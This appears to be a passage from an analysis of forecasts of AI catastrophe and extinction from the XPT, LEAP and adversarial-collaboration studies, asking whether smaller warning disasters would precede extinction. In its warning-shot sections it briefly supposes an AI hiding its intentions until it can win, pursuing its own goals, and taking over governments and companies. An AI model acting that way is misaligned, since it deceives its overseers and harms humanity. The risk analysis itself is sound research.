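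The experts placed exactly half of the century's risk after 2050 in both scenarios, which is harder to explain. If most of the risk came with AGI's arrival, rapid progress should have moved it well before 2050, and slow progress should have pushed it later. The experts may have expected highly capable AI to stay dangerous for decades. They may also have chosen one pattern of risk over time and multiplied it by about five for the rapid scenario.

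The XPT experts' forecast of 0.04 points a year before 2030 is more comparable to LEAP's 0.07, which assumes no particular rate of AI progress, than to the 0.22 in LEAP's rapid scenario. The XPT figure averages over everything the participants thought might happen, including little progress at all, while the 0.22 assumes rapid progress. The difference between 0.04 and 0.22 therefore doesn't show that experts have become five times as worried.

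Even that comparison needs care, because the two studies recruited different kinds of experts and the XPT's eight years to 2030 include several with much weaker AI. If the XPT experts had placed all of their 0.35% risk in the last four and a half years of that period, their yearly risk for those years would have been about 0.08 percentage points, almost the same as LEAP's.

### Dates for the smaller event

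LEAP's lower threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, came with more precise dates. Experts and superforecasters both gave such an event a 25% chance of happening by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035, if it happens at all. Multiplying by each group's forecast for 2050 gives the overall chances:

| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% × 25% = 15.5% | 62% × 50% = 31% | 62% |
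| Superforecasters | 70% × 25% = 17.5% | 70% × 50% = 35% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that "if it happens" means "if it happens by 2050", but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no date for the condition. If panellists meant an event at any time, the chance that it ever happens could be from 62% to 100%, which would put the experts' figures between 15.5% and 25% for 2031 and between 31% and 50% for 2035. The multiplied figures in the table are therefore the lowest that fit the experts' answers.

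The forecasts count only the first event, which noticeably lowers the later yearly figures when probabilities are this high. The experts' forecasts rise by 2.8 percentage points a year up to 2031, 3.9 from then to 2035 and 2.1 from 2035 to 2050. Most of the drop after 2035 comes from this way of counting, because the event has already happened in 31% of futures by then. Among the futures that have so far escaped it, the yearly chance is about 3.0%, then 4.9%, then 3.9%. The same correction hardly matters for catastrophe, because at least 95% of futures are still free of one in 2050 on any of these groups' medians.

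The panel thought this smaller event could happen before AGI. The experts' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's previous survey wave imply about a 20% chance that most panellists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists, compared with a 31% chance of the smaller event by 2035. Someone who held all these views would have to assign at least 11 of those 31 percentage points to futures without AGI by 2039.

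### Answers by rule of thumb

People who see 2030, 2050 and 2100 side by side may simply pick three rising numbers, starting low, without working out what they imply for each year. LEAP's 1%, 5% and 10% under rapid progress could easily have come about this way. If so, they are not the considered views about particular dates that this analysis has so far taken them to be.

Some XPT participants didn't check that their answers were consistent across dates. One participant recalled forecasters who thought an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and another reported answers that were just as baffling or worse.

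The clearest evidence comes from the survey after the tournament, in which participants estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. They also estimated the chance of the same growth by 2100, in a question that didn't mention AI. The second chance can't be lower than the first, because the deadline is thirty years later. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100 among superforecasters, and 15% and 5% among AI experts.

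The medians can't be in this order if the same people answered both questions and each answered consistently. Each question was answered by 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts, so at least some people probably contradicted themselves. They may have judged one question by their impressions of AI and the other by the history of economic growth. They also answered without financial incentives or discussion with teammates, so the tournament forecasts may be more careful.

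Superforecasters' estimates of when AI would transform the world also depended heavily on how researchers obtained them. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, researchers put the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency into a model by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. The result was about a 35% chance by 2070, nine times the chance superforecasters gave when asked directly. Affordable computing power doesn't guarantee that anyone builds such a system, but that alone can hardly explain a ninefold gap.

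The superforecasters put the yearly risk of a catastrophe from asteroids and other natural hazards about twice as high after 2030 as before, although there is little reason for asteroids to become more dangerous then. A doubling can therefore appear without good reason, but AI's 29-fold rise is far too large to dismiss in the same way. They also put the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe about a third lower after 2050. That is a larger fall than they gave for AI, so AI's fall may reflect a general tendency to add too little risk for the years between 2050 and 2100.

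Natural hazards are an imperfect comparison because the organisers counted alien invasion among them. This led the superforecaster Peter McCluskey, who describes the tournament in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, to raise a 0.01% estimate of natural extinction risk to 2%. McCluskey worried that aliens might be watching Earth and become nervous this century about humanity's ability to settle other star systems. Few participants took the idea seriously, so it can hardly have affected the median.

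The organisers used reciprocal scoring only for dates after 2030. For extinction by 2030, the ordinary scoring rule gave participants a reason to answer zero, because anyone who predicted extinction correctly would not be alive to collect the money. If some participants acted on this, the forecasts for 2030 are too low and the rise afterwards is exaggerated. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants were bolder about distant dates, which would exaggerate the rise further.

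The medians don't reflect a minority who expected the danger much sooner. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88 people, that answer alone would raise the mean to about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the final median.

McCluskey would have preferred participants to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. Forecasts of when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would improve would show more directly whether the forecast risk rose after 2030 because of participants' views about AI or because of the choice of dates.

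## What the gap between catastrophe and extinction forecasts says about warning disasters

The forecasts give the chance of AI disasters of various sizes by various dates. Anyone deciding how urgently to act also needs to know whether a smaller disaster is likely to come before one that ends humanity, and early enough for people to respond.

Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median XPT forecasts for 2100 were 12% for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction. The difference of 9 percentage points covers catastrophes that humanity survives, at least until 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a difference of 1.75 points. A survivable catastrophe is three times as likely as extinction on the experts' figures, and between four and five times as likely on the superforecasters'. These ratios alone don't establish that a survivable disaster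 will probably come first and give humanity a chance to learn from it.

The experts' figures imply that if AI causes a catastrophe this century, there is at least a 75% chance (9 out of 12) that humanity will survive the first one and still exist in 2100. But people worried about extinction also need to know whether a smaller disaster would come first if AI did wipe out humanity. The 9 points can't show this, because they describe futures in which humanity survives, and extinction happens only in the other 3. Similarly, most people survive their first heart attack, yet many of those who die of one had no earlier attack to warn them.

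### Two worlds with the same forecasts

In 100 equally likely futures matching the experts' forecasts, AI causes a catastrophe in 12, and 3 of those 12 end in extinction. There are two extreme ways to fill in the rest.

In the "sudden" world, extinction always comes without an earlier disaster. An AI system seems safe until it attacks, and it continues until humanity is extinct. The 9 survivable catastrophes all happen in other futures, and extinction follows none of them.

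In the "stepwise" world, every extinction follows a separate, earlier catastrophe. AI kills a tenth of humanity, the survivors regain control, and years later another AI system kills everyone. In the other 9 futures, no second catastrophe follows the first.

| | Sudden world | Stepwise world |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12 | 12 |
| Futures that end in extinction by 2100 | 3 | 3 |
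| Futures with a separate catastrophe that humanity survives at the time | 9 | 12 |
| Extinctions that follow such a catastrophe | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Chance of extinction after such a catastrophe | 0% | 25% |

A forecaster who believed in either world would have given the XPT the same answers, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, because the forecasts are totals for the century and don't show the order of events. Any mixture of the two worlds would fit the forecasts equally well.

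In the sudden world, a government that waits for a catastrophe before acting can't prevent any of the extinctions, but in the stepwise world, a better response to the first catastrophe than forecasters expected could prevent all three.

XPT participants argued about how much warning there would be, although the questions did not require a numerical estimate. Hadshar records that some teams expected an AI able to improve itself to become very advanced very quickly, which might leave people only a few attempts at making such systems safe. This suggests a sudden catastrophe with little warning. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to summarise the other's best arguments. One worried participant wrote that the sceptics expected people to have time to improve safety by trial and error before anyone built an AI that could defeat humanity. If so, smaller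 failures would come first, and people would learn enough from them to prevent such a defeat.

### Why the 9 points are a poor count of warnings

A catastrophe that humanity survives may warn of a different danger from the one that later causes extinction. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, governments might respond with strict controls on laboratories and synthetic DNA. Those controls would do little to stop an AI system that pursues its own goals.

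The 9 points may also include catastrophes that served as warnings and prevented extinction. Suppose that AI kills a tenth of humanity in 2060, the survivors ban the technology, and the ban prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened in 2070. That future counts towards catastrophe and not towards extinction, but so does one in which there was never any further danger, and the totals can't be used to tell the two apart.

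A warning can also come from the same disaster that ends in extinction, since any extinction this century would pass the 10% threshold before killing everyone. That warning is useful only if people have time to act. An attack that kills a tenth of humanity on Monday and nearly everyone by Friday gives no useful warning, but a collapse of food production over four years might. The speed of the disaster and the survivors' ability to stop it matter more than whether it counts as one disaster or two.

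The 2100 deadline creates the opposite problem, because it can separate a catastrophe from an extinction that follows it. If AI caused a catastrophe in 2095 and extinction in 2110, the XPT would count only the catastrophe. This could particularly affect the superforecasters' figures because, assuming AGI by 2070, they expected two-thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 to fall after 2100. Some of the catastrophes in their 1.75-point gap might therefore be early stages of later extinctions. The AI experts placed only a seventh of that risk after 2100, so the deadline probably affects their figures less.

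Neither XPT question counts a permanent loss of human control without mass death. If AI systems took over every government and company in 2060 but kept people alive and fed, that would not change how either question resolves. The adversarial collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe would probably exclude this outcome too. One worried participant lowered their estimate during the project because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover". For people who consider a permanent takeover about as bad as extinction, the 3% leaves out some of the outcomes they most want to be warned about. Some of the 9 points could also come from disasters that include a takeover, after which billions of survivors could no longer act on the warning.

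Finally, a disaster at the 10% threshold would kill 800 million people, far more than most people mean by a warning. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million, about a tenth as many. A disaster that large might destroy many of the institutions that would have to respond to it. Rosenberg and colleagues defined a "warning shot" as an event that kills more than 10,000 people, a threshold about 80,000 times lower. The XPT figures therefore don't rule out smaller warnings. Even in the sudden world, dozens of accidents that each killed thousands of people could precede every extinction without changing either XPT number.

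### What LEAP's lower threshold adds

LEAP's forecasts support a stronger conclusion about small disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median forecast for 2050 was 62% for the smaller event (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage). At the 10% threshold, their median forecasts for the same year were 1% under slow AI progress and 5% under rapid progress.

The 62% forecast isn't exactly comparable with the 1% and 5% forecasts, because only those two are conditional on a scenario, slow and rapid AI progress respectively. Subtracting them from 62% gives gaps of 61 and 57 percentage points. If the panel had also forecast the smaller event by scenario, it might have given, for example, 45% under slow progress and 80% under rapid progress, which would make the gaps 44 and 75 points. The experts' overall forecast of 2% for the 10% threshold is a better comparison for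 the 62%, and the gap between them is about 60 points.

The typical expert therefore seems to expect a small AI disaster by 2050 but not a global one. This conclusion is fairly safe, because no plausible adjustment for scenarios or medians would close a gap of 60 points. But it covers only the period to 2050, and a global disaster could still follow a small one later in the century.

By the same figures, the smaller event would be a weak warning. Every global AI catastrophe would also meet the lower threshold. Someone who gives a catastrophe by 2050 a 2% chance and the smaller event a 62% chance would therefore raise the first estimate only to 3.2% (2/62) after learning only that the smaller event will happen by then. The increase is small because this person already thought the smaller event was likely. An early or unusually large disaster could be more informative, but it is also less likely.

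The chance that a catastrophe would follow a smaller disaster depends on when the catastrophe comes. The experts' forecasts imply about a 31% chance of a smaller disaster by 2035. If the two kinds of disaster were unrelated, a catastrophe in 2035 would have about a 31% chance of following a smaller one, and the 62% figure would apply only to a catastrophe at the end of 2050. But they are probably related. Careless deployment would make both more likely, which should raise these figures, while an AI that hides its intentions until it can win would lower them.

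### The closest anyone has come to measuring the order

Forecasts collected by Rosenberg and colleagues give a rough estimate of how likely an existential catastrophe would be after an early warning. In a ten-minute exercise, they asked forecasters how likely it was that by 2030 an AI system would cause more than 10,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage within three days. The median was 17% in the worried group and 3% among the sceptics. The worried group put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 32% if this happened and 22% if it didn't. For the sceptics, the figures were 0.25% and 0.10%.

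The worried group's answers can be used to estimate what share of existential catastrophes would follow an early disaster. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the early disaster would happen in 1,700, and 32% of those, or 544, would end in existential catastrophe. It wouldn't happen in the other 8,300, and 22% of those, or 1,826, would end in existential catastrophe. So 544 of the 2,370 existential catastrophes, or about 23%, would come in futures with an early disaster.

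The next table repeats this calculation for the sceptics and for the question about "escalating" disasters. That question required a first event with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a second within three years with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage.

| Early warning, by 2030 | Share of existential catastrophes with this warning, sceptics | Same, worried group |
|---|---|---|
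| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | 7% | 23% |
| Escalating disasters, ten-minute forecast | 0.6% | 14% |
| Escalating disasters, one-hour forecast | 3% | 4% |

These shares cover only warnings before the end of 2030, less than eight years after the survey, while the existential catastrophe could come at any time up to 2100. They therefore do not show that most existential catastrophes would come without a warning. Many of the remaining 77% could follow disasters in the 2030s or later, so the 23% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often any warning would come first. This minimum is approximate, because an existential catastrophe before 2030 could itself count as the early disaster.

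The figures are also fragile because they combine medians from groups of only 11 people. When the worried participants spent an hour on the escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk of extinction after such events was 17%, but one participant put it at 90% and another at 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues also had to drop 13 forecasts from the project, about 2% of the total, because they were logically inconsistent.

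### Forecasts that already count on a response

A warning disaster is useful only if people respond to it. Some LEAP panellists expected smaller events to lead to protective rules, and their forecasts reflected this. That expectation lowers a person's forecast at the 10% threshold but not their forecast for the smaller event, so it widens the gap between the two.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a small AI disaster by 2050. She thinks that without new rules, a tenth of such disasters would lead to a global catastrophe, which makes the risk 6%. She expects governments to treat the disaster as a warning and pass rules that prevent two-thirds of those catastrophes, so she reports 2%. If governments see the 2%, decide that the danger is small and pass no rules, the risk rises back to 6%. Her forecast was low because she expected governments to pass the rules, so it would be a mistake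 to use it as a reason not to pass them.

LEAP's published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this expectation, but the adversarial collaboration provides some indirect evidence. The second disaster in an escalating pair would almost always count as a single warning disaster too, so we can estimate how likely each group thought escalation was, given a warning disaster, by dividing the medians from the ten-minute forecasts. This suggests a probability of about half for the worried group (9% divided by 17%) and only about 7% for the sceptics (0.2% divided by 3%). The sceptics may have trusted society to fix the problem after the first disaster, or they may simply have thought that two such large disasters in quick succession were unlikely. The institute's summary of the project names the adequacy of society's response as one of the main sources of disagreement between the groups.

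One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, thought a limited incident might reduce the risk if it raised enough alarm. But if the harm continued or grew over the next few years, Blake would become more worried, because that would suggest the expected safeguards weren't working.

Governments may also respond before any disaster. The median LEAP expert put the chance of a government restricting an AI release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Panellists who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. They saw the decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived, even though the model had killed nobody. Those who expected a restriction later argued that voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its release.

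Precautions can also prevent later warning disasters. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post that reviews forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, suggests that strict cybersecurity and limits on releasing models might prevent any notable incident until AI systems were capable enough to get around them. The first incident could then be quite large. Because such rules did not exist when it was written, the post instead predicts that incidents will grow gradually as more capable systems leak or become freely available. This isn't a good argument against precautions, since the small disasters they prevent would also kill people. But a long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety when strict rules are in place.

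One Manifold question defined a warning by its effect rather than its death toll. *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* required a single event that made more than two major AI organisations turn sharply towards alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. At one point before the deadline, traders put the chance at 18%. A frightening laboratory result could count even if it harmed nobody, but an accident that killed 10,000 people wouldn't if companies carried on as before. The question excluded gradual changes in attitude after several smaller events, so it could miss a real response that built up slowly.

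### Questions that would measure the order directly

Researchers could learn much more about warning disasters by asking each forecaster four questions:

1. What is the chance that by 2100 AI causes a disaster that kills at least 1 million people, after which humanity survives and remains in control for at least a year?
2. What is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by 2100 if such a disaster happens first, and what is the chance if it doesn't?
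3. If AI does cause extinction or a permanent loss of control by 2100, what is the chance that such a disaster happened at least a year earlier?
4. If such a disaster happens, what is the chance that the governments of the leading AI countries adopt binding safety limits within two years, and what is the later risk with and without those limits?

If the death toll in these questions were raised to a tenth of humanity, the answer to the third would be 0% in the invented sudden world and 100% in the invented stepwise world. Requiring a year's delay excludes cases where a single fast process passes the threshold on its way to extinction, and including loss of control covers takeovers without mass death. Researchers could repeat the questions at 10,000 deaths and at a tenth of humanity to see which disasters forecasters would treat as informative.

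Comparing the answers would also reveal inconsistencies. Suppose a forecaster gives the disaster a 20% chance, puts the risk of the final outcome at 9% if the disaster comes first, and puts the overall risk of that outcome at 3%. The disaster then precedes the final outcome in 20% × 9%, or 1.8%, of futures. That is 60% of the 3% overall risk, so the answer to the third question must be 60%. A forecaster who wrote 10% would have to reconsider at least one answer.

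The questions would need a precise test of causation. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a disaster as AI-caused if more than 80% of a panel agreed that it would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Under their rules, the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence was possible without AI, but a terrorist's much deadlier AI-designed bioweapon would. They also excluded falls in companies' market value, which is sensible for any version of the questions that includes financial damage. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek became popular would count, and two of the Manifold questions had not clearly ruled it out.

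No published study appears to have asked the third question. For the second, the conditional trees study asked about a million deaths only on the assumption that the world responded badly, and Rosenberg and colleagues asked only about disasters before 2030. The Metaculus question about whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity doesn't cover whether smaller disasters would come first.

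Nobody would be left to score the answers to the third question if humanity went extinct. The first and fourth are easier to check, especially with a deadline such as 2035, because people would survive to see whether a disaster had happened and how governments had responded. LEAP already surveys the same experts and superforecasters several times a year, so it could ask all four questions and see whether the answers change after a real accident.
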